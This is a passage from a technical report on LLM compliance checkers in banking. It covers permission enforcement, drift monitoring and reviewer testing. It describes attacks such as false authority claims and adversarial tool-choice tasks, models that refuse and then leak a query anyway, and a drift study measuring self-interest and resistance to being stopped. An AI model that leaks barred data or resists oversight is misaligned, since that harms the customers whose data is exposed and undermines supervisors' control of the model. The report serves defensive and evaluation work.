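| GPT-4o mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The check helped every model here, and the weakest model gained the most. It was less reliable in other set-ups. When the prompts included worked examples, adding the check lowered GPT-4o mini's score on Spider from 0.832 to 0.775. The score also depended on which model did the checking. GPT-4o mini scored 0.877 when it checked its own queries, but 0.675 when Llama 3.1 checked them.

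The separate check performed worse with long policies. On BIRD, GPT-4o mini's score with the check fell from 0.904 for short policies (about 2,700 characters) to 0.690 for long ones (about 22,700). Klisura and colleagues also report that leakage, the share of barred queries that the system let through, rose from 5.5% to 33.0%. But they report elsewhere that the same check refused 97.4% of barred queries under long policies, which would put leakage at only 2.6%. The two figures are consistent if the 33.0% is a share of all queries and one of the two measures counts the opposite error. If so, the check was wrong on about a third of queries under long policies, but it is unclear whether it mostly disclosed too much or refused too much.

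Smaller models such as Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway. The harness should therefore read the decision first and discard anything that follows a refusal.

### Why a database permission is easier to verify

The answer key in both studies came from a program that compared each query with the policy. That is possible because a database permission has an exact form. Fei and Yang write each one as a table, a column and an operation, such as reading or changing data. If P(q) is the set of permissions that query q needs and Π(r) is the set that role r holds, the rule is:

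allow q only if P(q) ⊆ Π(r)

The role must hold every permission that the query needs. Suppose a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The query needs the amounts in the sales table and the employee numbers and departments in the staff table. If the analyst may read only the sales table, software can list the missing permissions and reject the query. The software reaches the same decision however the analyst words the request, and an auditor can repeat the check years later.

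A language model adds little when access rules are exact enough to evaluate in code. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) trained Mistral 7B to decide who may submit, review or grade homework, and the model reached 98.5% accuracy. The correct answers came from code that evaluated the policy rules, such as that nobody may review their own work, so that code would have scored 100%.

Permissions written in ordinary language are much harder to apply and to grade. OrgAccess, a synthetic test of workplace permissions, gives a model a user's permissions and a request, and the model chooses full, partial or no access. Each case combines one, three or five of 40 kinds of permission, such as limits on budget, location or outside vendors. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.86 for the three outcomes when a case had one permission, and between 0.24 and 0.28 when it had five.

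When Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on OrgAccess, its average F1 fell from 0.29 with one permission to 0.20 with five, and it never correctly granted full access when a case combined three or five. A separate check raised the averages only to 0.38 and 0.25. The drop probably overstates the models' weakness. Guessing at random among three equally common outcomes would score about 0.33, so errors in the answer key may partly explain the low scores. Another language model wrote most of the cases, and experts had to correct hundreds of them.

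### Training the model on roles

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, fine-tuned models for two fictional organisations with 20 roles each. One had a chief executive above 19 equal subordinates, and the other had four departments with managers. Some of the requests came from a public collection that the researchers divided among the roles by topic, and GPT-4.1 mini generated the others. The team trained both small classifiers and larger language models to grant or deny access, and also trained the larger models to answer or refuse requests directly.

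The best classifier on the public requests was right 90.0% of the time, and the best on the generated requests was right 89.3%. Both were much more likely to grant an unauthorised request than to deny a legitimate one. They denied 4.7% and 2.0% of legitimate requests, respectively, but granted 18.9% and 25.2% of unauthorised ones. Models that answered directly granted between 24% and 50% of unauthorised requests.

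Both classifiers rejected 99.8% of requests from roles that did not exist in the organisation, but only 81% and 75% of requests from real roles that lacked permission. Requests of the second kind matter most inside a bank, where a login already keeps strangers out and the person asking is usually a colleague from another department. A model trained without examples of false claims of authority, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", resisted them about 70% of the time. Training on such examples raised this to 87%.

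Fine-tuned models also do worse on unfamiliar databases. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Spider, and it scored 0.933 on new Spider cases, better than any system with a separate check, but only 0.663 on BIRD. Fei and Yang found that training can make a model refuse requests it should answer. Training cut the violation rate of Qwen2.5 14B on Spider from 36.9% to 4.3%, but raised these mistaken refusals from 0.5% to 19.9% of all requests. On LiveSQLBench, the trained model gave a correct and permitted answer to only 3.5% of the requests it should have answered, down from 10.5% before training.

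### Changing the model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers. Two recent methods change these numbers according to the user's permissions without changing the original model. Both rely on the finding that the same question produces recognisably different numbers when the prompt describes a different permission.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first run sample questions for each department and average the resulting numbers. Each average serves as that department's "anchor". When a user asks a question, software measures how far the model's numbers are from the anchor for the user's own department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software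 adjusts them:

h′ = h + α(c_own − h) − β Σ(c_other − h)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, c_own is the anchor for the user's department, and the sum runs over the anchors of the departments the user may not access. The first adjustment pulls the model towards permitted answers, and the second pushes it away from barred ones. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, which gives the pull much more weight than the push.

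The test used 11,000 synthetic questions about five departments. The method reduced violation rates to between 0.5% and 0.9%, but stating the policy in the prompt already kept them to between 1.8% and 3.3%. The measure counts restricted terms in the answer, so it could miss a paraphrase. The results against deliberate attacks are more impressive. About 9% of attacks succeeded against the method, compared with about 29% when the prompt stated the policy.

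*Permit* learns its adjustments from examples. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the difference that permissions made, so the method can adjust a small part of the representation and leave the rest mostly unchanged. On hospital records with four levels of access, stating the policy in the prompt resulted in leakage of 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. *Permit* reduced leakage to 0.0% and 2.5%. Llama's answers were about as good as before, and Qwen's were much better. Under attack, Llama's leakage with *Permit* was 1.0%.

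Finding no leaks is encouraging but does not show that leaks are impossible. The researchers offer no formal guarantee and present the method as an addition to existing access control.

### Inside the model or outside it?

The best argument for enforcement inside the model is that an outside filter controls what data the model receives but not what the model infers from it. Catching these inferences requires a check that assesses the meaning of the answer. Suppose a role may read hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. A query that multiplies the two permitted columns passes the database check and reveals the salary. The same can happen with text, for example if the call-centre assistant combines two harmless notes and suggests that a suspicious-activity report exists.

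The argument shows that filters are not enough, but not that current internal methods can make up for what filters miss. Fei and Yang left inferred information out of their test. Zhang and colleagues say their method may struggle when information from several departments is combined, and they did not test conversations in which a user collects hints over several turns. An organisation can also block a known inference outside the model, for example by barring access to hourly wages as well as salaries, but some users will then lose data they need.

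A refusal that depends on probability also gives no guarantee. If an assistant discloses barred data in one out of every 1,000 forbidden requests and receives 50,000 such requests a year, it will make about 50 disclosures. Withholding barred records from the model prevents this, because it can't quote a record it never received. Tools can be restricted in the same way. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) found that three models given a list of permitted tools still chose a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of adversarial tasks, while a filter outside the model made this impossible.

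Permissions also change faster than anyone can retrain and retest a model. An investigator who moves to the call centre at noon should lose access to reports immediately. A database administrator can remove that access by changing one entry. Almheiri and colleagues did not study how to add or change roles after training, and a model that has learned the old roles might keep applying them.

This suggests that in a compliance system, code outside the model should establish who is asking, remove the records and tools that the person may not use, and check every query. The prompt should still state the user's role so that the model can refuse clearly instead of answering from the wrong columns. If even the existence of a record is secret, the prompt must not mention that record.

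A second model is most useful for checking finished text when the restrictions depend on what the text means, as with a customer letter that an investigator has drafted after reading a report. The model can flag possible hints about the report for the officer who approves the letter. The officer spends some time reading false alarms, and may still catch a hint that the model misses.

Fine-tuning suits restrictions that apply to everyone and rarely change. In a separate test by Almheiri and colleagues, a trained model refused more than 99% of questions on topics barred for all staff, but it was much less reliable at distinguishing one employee's permissions from another's. Methods that alter internal representations are still experimental, and they need access to the model's inner workings, which most companies that rent a model don't have. A bank that runs its own model could try one of these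 methods behind its filters. It should test the method with requests from staff in the wrong department, long policies and staff who have just changed jobs, and count permitted requests that are refused as well as disclosures.

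## How can a system in use be checked over time?

A test before launch covers one version of a system and one set of cases. Both can change once the system is in use, and most changes cause no error message, so an organisation has to keep measuring the system's mistakes for as long as it relies on the system. The main methods are rerunning a stored test and having experts check a random sample of live cases. Both work, but they are slower and less sensitive than most managers would expect.

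### What can change after approval

Suppose a bank has approved its loan checker and officers no longer read the files it clears. Six things can then change, and no single signal reveals all of them.

| What changes | Example | Signal that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | The supplier updates the model without changing its name | Different answers on the fixed test set |
| The prompt or harness | A developer shortens the prompt to save money | A log of every configuration change, with a rerun of the fixed test set after each one |
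| The document store | A failed update leaves last year's policy in the archive | The age of the fetched documents, and the share of checks that end in "missing information" |
| The incoming cases | A new branch brings in farm loans | The mix of loan types, and errors in a random sample of live files |
| The rules | The bank lowers the amount above which a loan needs collateral | A mismatch between the policy version in the action log and the one in force |
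| Users' habits | Officers stop opening the evidence, or applicants learn which wording passes | Time spent per file, how often officers overrule the checker, and repeated submissions |

A change in the provider's model is hard to detect from outside. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Pinning a dated version does not address the other five changes, but it largely removes this risk until the supplier retires that version. The bank then needs a new acceptance test.

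A rule change is unusual because it alters the right answer. A checker that still applies the old rule becomes wrong on the affected cases, and so does the test set's answer key. Unless someone relabels those cases, the test will keep counting the checker's outdated answers as correct.

### Why error and latency dashboards miss wrong answers

Most companies already have dashboards that show whether their software responds, how long it takes and how many requests fail. A wrong verdict can leave all of these figures unchanged, because a checker that wrongly marks a loan "compliant" takes about as long as one that is right and returns its answer in the same format. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such problems silent failures.

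*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes two failures in live systems. In one, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the software filled the gaps with stored or default values. The responses had the right format but lacked important fields, so the system approved some requests it should have refused. The logs showed no failures. The other system had 100 to 150 milliseconds to make each decision. Under heavy load, it skipped some of the data and switched to a simpler model. Its decisions got worse, but the latency dashboard showed no problem because the responses were still fast enough.

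These are one practitioner's observations, and Pandey gives no data to check them. But the mechanism is ordinary, and a loan checker could easily do the same if a slow archive led the harness to go ahead without an annex. The harness should either stop such a case or record the shortcut, so that the bank can count the verdicts reached with a document missing or with a backup model.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 36 public incidents, 19 of which were silent, meaning they raised no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. This share is a poor guide to how often failures are silent in general, because incidents that reach courts and newspapers are unusually serious and Bajaj labelled them alone, apart from a check on 20. Five of the 19 were failures of the measuring system, which the paper treats as silent by definition. The contrast between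 types of failure is more believable, because none of the four infrastructure failures was silent and dashboards are designed to catch those.

### Rerunning the fixed test set

Rerunning the fixed test set is the easiest way to detect a change in the system itself. Weekly reruns would also catch changes the supplier has not announced.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without measurements, propose a simple statistic for comparing one version of a system with the next:

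D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a case, and g(x) is the outcome a version gives it, such as "compliant" or a referral to a person. D is the probability that the two versions give the same case different outcomes. The bank estimates D as the share of test files whose outcome changes.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 test files get a different verdict after an update, so D is 6%. Some of these changes are run-to-run variation. If two runs of the old version already disagree on 28 files, about the rate Yorke measured, the update accounts for roughly half of the changes.

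D also doesn't show whether the new version is better. If 30 verdicts went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged. If the split is 45 and 15, accuracy has fallen by three percentage points. D is 6% in both cases, so an expert has to read the 60 files to find out whether accuracy changed.

The statistic also misses a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, as Abbas and colleagues point out. For example, the checker might still refer a file to an officer but now give the wrong reason. D is also zero if both versions make the same mistake, and it doesn't cover new types of loan. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of shifted cases as well as the permanent set. For the bank, the fresh set might be last month's farm loans.

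The bank should keep part of the fixed test set hidden from its developers so they cannot tune the system to it. Cases the system got wrong in live use are worth adding, but in a separate part of the set. Otherwise the overall score will fall only because the test has become harder.

### Separating change from noise

If accuracy on the 1,000 files falls from 94% to 93%, the bank needs to know whether an unchanged system could have produced the same drop. Kaplan built an instrument to answer this kind of question about a model's dispositions, such as whether it accepts being stopped or seeks more resources than its task requires. Kaplan didn't apply it to compliance verdicts, but the method would work much the same way.

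Checking a system over time begins with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

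Kaplan then measured where the noise came from. Another language model had scored the answers, and rescoring the same answers showed that this scorer contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision much more than finding a better scorer.

The next step is to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

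minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. With 30 questions per disposition, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable difference was about three points where the model nearly always gave the same answer and up to 11 points where its answers varied more. Halving that difference would take four times as many questions. Adding wordings helps much less, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be similar.

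When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. Reporting that any change is probably smaller than three points is more useful than reporting "no drift".

If 60 of the bank's 1,000 files have changed verdicts, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.77 points, so the test can reliably detect a change of about 2.2 points. The three-point drop in the earlier example was almost certainly not chance, but a one-point drop could easily be. The bank should run both versions on the same server if it can, because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to three points between servers.

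Kaplan's most worrying result is that the effect of harmful training data depended on whether the model's reasoning was switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the rate was 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a bank should rerun its fixed test set under every setting that the live system can use, including any backup mode of the kind Pandey described.

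An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's combined score across seven dispositions moved by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points. A loan checker could fail on one rule and still have a good average score. Kaplan's experiments used two small models that had been deliberately retrained and did not test a supplier's ordinary update, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

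### Sampling the files that the checker cleared

The bank also needs experts to label live files. Labelling only the files that the checker flagged would save work, but it would not reveal missed violations.

Take the earlier example of a checker that flags 670 of 10,000 files, of which 180 are in breach. Suppose that it flags only about 580 files this month and that 90 of them are in breach. There are at least two possible explanations:

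| | The checker has got worse | Breaches have become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Files in breach | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 490 | 495 |
| Missed violations | 110 | 10 |

The officers would see almost the same flags whether the checker had got worse or breaches had become rarer, however carefully they read them. But the checker would have cleared 110 loans in breach in the first case and only ten in the second. The officers could distinguish the two by checking a random sample of 400 cleared files, which would contain about five missed violations if the checker had got worse and usually none or one if breaches had become rarer.

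Software should therefore draw the monthly sample at random from all files, including cleared ones. As in the acceptance test, the experts should not see the checker's verdicts. If each file takes half an hour to review, 400 files take 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. The bank can sample large or unusual loans more heavily to make better use of that time, but it must then weight the results to reflect how common those loans are.

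### A control chart for 400 files a month

A control chart plots the number of errors in each sample against a limit that the organisation has set in advance. Suppose the bank's checker gave the wrong result on 2% of files when the bank approved it, and experts now label 400 random files a month. They should find eight errors on average. The number will vary even if nothing has changed, with a standard deviation of:

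√(np(1 − p)) = √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8

A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, which is 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4, so the alarm goes off at 17 errors. An unchanged checker would reach 17 in about 0.3% of months, or roughly once in 25 years.

The price of so few false alarms is a slow response to real ones. If the error rate doubles to 4%, experts will find 16 errors in an average month, which is still below the limit. The chance of an alarm in any one month is about 43%, and the average wait is 2.3 months. If the bank handles 10,000 files a month, the doubling adds 200 wrong results a month, or about 460 by the time of the alarm. Larger samples help a great deal:

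| Files sampled per month | Errors expected at 2% | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each month at 4% | Chance of an alarm within three months at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 28% | 63% |
| 400 | 8 | 17 | 43% | 82% |
| 800 | 16 | 28 | 79% | 99% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 49 | 98% | Over 99% |

The sample of 400 works well for detecting larger failures. If the error rate triples to 6%, the chance of an alarm each month is about 95%.

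A bank that can't afford more labels can lower the limit. An alarm at 14 errors would detect a doubling 73% of the time and would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. That seems acceptable for most lenders, since a false alarm takes a few days to investigate. The bank can also keep a running three-month total. With a limit of 39 errors in 1,200 files, it would detect a doubling about 92% of the time once the higher rate had lasted for the full three months.

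The baseline is also uncertain. If the 2% came from eight errors in 400 test files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so the error rate might appear to double without having changed. The first months of live samples will give a better estimate. But the bank should also keep a fixed upper limit on the error rate, because otherwise a checker that was poor from the start would be compared only with its own poor results.

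This chart counts false alarms and missed violations together, so a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. A separate chart for missed violations is much less sensitive because they are rare. In the example where 27% of flags were right, the checker missed 20 violations among 9,330 cleared files, so a sample of 400 cleared files would contain 0.9 on average. The three-standard-deviation limit is four, and if the number of missed violations doubled, the chance of reaching that limit would be less than 10% a month. The bank therefore also needs plenty of confirmed violations in its fixed test set, and a rule that any serious missed violation in the sample leads to an investigation.

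### Can other models do the checking?

Since expert labels are expensive, language models can be used instead to judge every live output. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source system that does this. Judge models score each response on criteria such as privacy and transparency. If a model's scores drop below a threshold, the system automatically takes it out of use ("quarantine"). If the judges disagree strongly, the system sends the case to a person.

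Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 cases, each with four yes-or-no questions. Dussert's answer key drew on published material from regulators and security bodies. The judges answered the questions in three different orders. The table shows how often they agreed with the key.

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
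| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The order of the questions should make no difference, but on privacy it changed phi4-mini's agreement from 77.5% to 52.5%. The largest model, mistral:7b, did hardly better than guessing. Its scores on every criterion were identical in all three orders, as they would be if it gave the same answers whatever the case contained. Its written reasons still supported its scores about 93% of the time, so a consistent explanation is poor evidence that a judge is right.

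Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. This probably overstates the benefit, because Dussert chose the assignments and measured the result on the same 49 cases. Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at 15 to 30 points, and experts have not yet validated the answer key. Larger models would probably do better, since the best ones in *AIReg-Bench* came close to the experts' median.

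A weak judge also makes real changes hard to see. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, whether or not the output contains a violation. If the true violation rate is p, then:

reported violation rate = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p

If each judgement has a 69.1% chance of being correct (a = 0.691), a doubling of the true rate from 2% to 4% raises the reported rate only from 31.7% to 32.4%. Detecting that increase reliably would take nearly 60,000 judgements before the change and as many after it.

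Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be very good to detect drift, because its biases cancel if the same judge scores both versions. This is a good reason to pin the judge's version and keep its questions in the same order. The biases don't cancel when scores are compared with a fixed pass mark like GOVLLM's. Dussert hasn't tested the automatic quarantine on live data. The disagreement rule is more promising because it gives experts cases to read in addition to the random sample. It can't replace the sample, because judges can agree on a wrong answer.

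### What NIST found

No official standard tells a bank how many files to sample or when to stop. The broadest official account of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
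|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable labels, no established baselines or thresholds, and difficulty detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many systems, and untracked indirect costs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
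| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Difficulty detecting models that behave deceptively |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations, and complicated, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, and incident logs that miss widespread harm |

The "compliance" category concerns whether the AI system itself follows the rules. Whether a loan checker's verdicts are still right falls under functionality, and the bank has to fill the gaps in that row itself. Participants also said it was unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues set out to document these problems and do not prescribe thresholds or a schedule.

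Commercial tools don't fill the gap either. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. None of the review's 94 sources covered a whole system from incoming data to business results. A bank that buys a monitoring product should test it too, for example by giving it a month of files with twice the usual error rate.

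### When to restrict or stop the system

The bank should choose its triggers before launch, because after an alarm there will always be an argument for waiting another month. The following set would suit the loan checker, though the numbers depend on what a bad loan costs:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The log shows a model, prompt or policy version that nobody approved | Stop the checker until the approved version is back and passes the fixed test set |
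| The checker repeatedly clears a confirmed breach that it used to catch | Officers read every check under that rule |
| 14 to 16 errors in the monthly sample | Investigate, and label a fresh sample of 400 files at once |
| 17 or more errors | Officers read every file while the bank investigates |
| One missed violation with serious consequences | Officers read every file of that type, and experts search the ones already cleared |
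| No completed sample for a month | Officers read every file until the results arrive |

Most of these responses restrict the checker without switching it off. Officers can still use its verdicts as advice, but no file goes through based on a verdict alone. The last trigger matters because monitoring tends to lapse when staff are busy, and a missing sample can otherwise look like a month without problems.

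The fixed test set helps locate the cause. If its results have changed along with the live error rate, the fault is probably in the model, prompt or harness, and the bank can return to the previous version if the supplier still offers it. If the fixed results are the same, returning to an earlier version is unlikely to help, and the bank should look at the incoming files, the document store and any recent rule changes.

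The bank also has to deal with loans it has already approved. An alarm in June may reflect a fault that began in April. Experts should therefore use the action log to find the files the faulty version cleared and recheck them, starting with the largest loans.

All of this requires people who can take over. A bank that has cut its team to the size needed to review 670 flagged files a month can't suddenly read all 10,000. Before launch, it should decide which officers it could call back and which applicants would have to wait.

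## Can people catch and challenge the model's mistakes?

In experiments, people who review automated suggestions catch careless errors fairly well but often miss misapplied rules, which are the main errors compliance reviewers need to catch. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers as well as its model. The people and companies it judges can catch some of the mistakes reviewers miss, but only if the organisation gives them specific reasons and has kept a record of how it reached its decision.

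### What reviewers catch and what they miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a suggested figure "according to the AI", which the worker could accept or reject. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven screens, on which four suggestions were wrong.

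| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of wrong suggestions that workers rejected |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the task's definition rules | 31% |

Workers who missed the last kind of error had the relevant rule at the bottom of their screen. Overall, workers were right about two-thirds of the time, while rejecting every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time. The percentages rest on very few tables and come from people without training in emissions accounting, so a credit officer may do much better. But the order is plausible for loan files too. An officer will probably notice a misspelt company name more readily than a covenant that belongs to an older loan.

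In one study, workers reviewed an AI's suggestions, and half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer suggestions than the others did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias, because the extra effort led people to let more wrong suggestions through. The report leaves out that accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, because workers who faced the extra step also rejected fewer correct suggestions. In a bank where staff review transactions that a model has cleared, the same reluctance to reject suggestions would mean fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

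Many review screens create the same imbalance by letting an officer agree with one click but requiring a written justification for disagreement. A bank could ask for a short reason either way. Beck and colleagues instead propose having one group judge the model's suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

Workers in the study who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did the quality of the first three suggestions. Everyone worked with suggestions, so the study cannot show how many mistakes people made because of the AI and how many because the task was hard.

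Other experiments address this by asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The risk from a piece of wrong advice must be higher, because in many of the 560 assessments the advice was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the estimates that followed them worse.

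People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were more likely to dismiss correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they notice problems the system fails to flag, as an officer must when a checker clears a bad loan.

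Expertise seems to help people catch a model's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This is encouraging for banks, though none of the experiments described here tested compliance officers.

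### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people checking answers on subjects they knew little about. In their first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

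The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading GPT-4's answer. The freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, while the model's answers were again right 75% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time. Doing the research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

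The participants were laypeople working with models that are now old, so the percentages will not carry over to a bank. The problem may still grow as models improve, because the model's knowledge will more often exceed the reviewer's. An earlier study had found that people working with a model did better than either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found signs that people had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Reviewers are therefore likely to add most when they have information the model lacks. For example, an officer who has visited a borrower's factory can correct a mistake that rereading the file would not reveal.

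### Green's objection

Many laws and policies let public bodies use algorithms if a person oversees them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies assume people can do this job, although nobody has thoroughly examined whether they can. If they can't, the requirement can do harm, because having a reviewer makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so it receives less scrutiny while its faults remain.

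The later experiments support much of this. People caught most of the simple errors, and experts generally did better than laypeople, so review can help, but an organisation cannot assume its reviewers will catch a given share of mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the checker missed 20 of the 200 breaches. Officers who read every file would leave about four of those 20 undetected if they caught 82% of them, and about 14 if they caught 31%.

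The best reply to Green is to test whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs to be tested directly. It lists automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps as reasons review may fail.

### Designing and testing the review

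A common proposal is to have officers record their own verdict before they see the model's. This makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. People gave their own answer first in the pathology, military and Recchia experiments, and the model still swayed some of them. None of these experiments compared that order with showing the AI's answer first. The clearest benefit is that the bank gets a record of every changed verdict and can have experts check whether the changes helped. Since the officer must read the whole file, the bank will probably want to require a first verdict only for a random sample of loans and for its largest ones.

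Showing reviewers the case against the model's verdict may also help. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate across all questions. Another option is to hide the model's answer when the model is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, which correspond to missed violations in compliance work.

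Planted test cases give the most direct measure of whether reviewers catch errors. The bank puts files with known wrong verdicts into the officers' normal queue and counts how many they correct. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend on AI too much. The planted errors should include misapplied rules, because almost any reviewer would do well on a test made up of typing errors. The queue also needs planted files with correct verdicts, to identify officers who reject verdicts too often. Software must recognise every planted file and stop it before anyone pays out a loan.

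A single officer's score is only a rough estimate. Someone who catches 40 of 50 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 66% and 90%, so it is better to judge the team's combined results and use individual scores mainly for training.

Reviewers also need time. A bank that expects an officer to review 60 files in an eight-hour day allows eight minutes for each. If a careful reading takes half an hour, the officer has to accept most verdicts without checking them. Darapaneni and colleagues add that reviewers must know they may overrule the system, and that doing so should not harm their careers where the organisation measures throughput. They also recommend including cases with known errors in training, and showing reviewers the model's confidence and limits when they make a decision.

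Practice without the model matters too, especially if officers may have to take over when it fails. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, three months after they began using AI, clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it, but caution that research on such effects is at an early stage.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Most organisations can easily measure how often their reviewers overrule the model. The number means little on its own. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, h the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn and f the share of right verdicts that they overturn, then:

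override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, and compare two teams of reviewers:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overturned, out of 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Right verdicts overturned, out of 9,500 | 95 | 395 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 195 | 795 |

The two teams overrule the model equally often, but Team A removes most of the model's errors, while Team B leaves the bank with more errors than it would have had without review. Planted cases measure h and f separately, so they can be used to distinguish the two teams. A second expert can also reread a random sample of a team's decisions.

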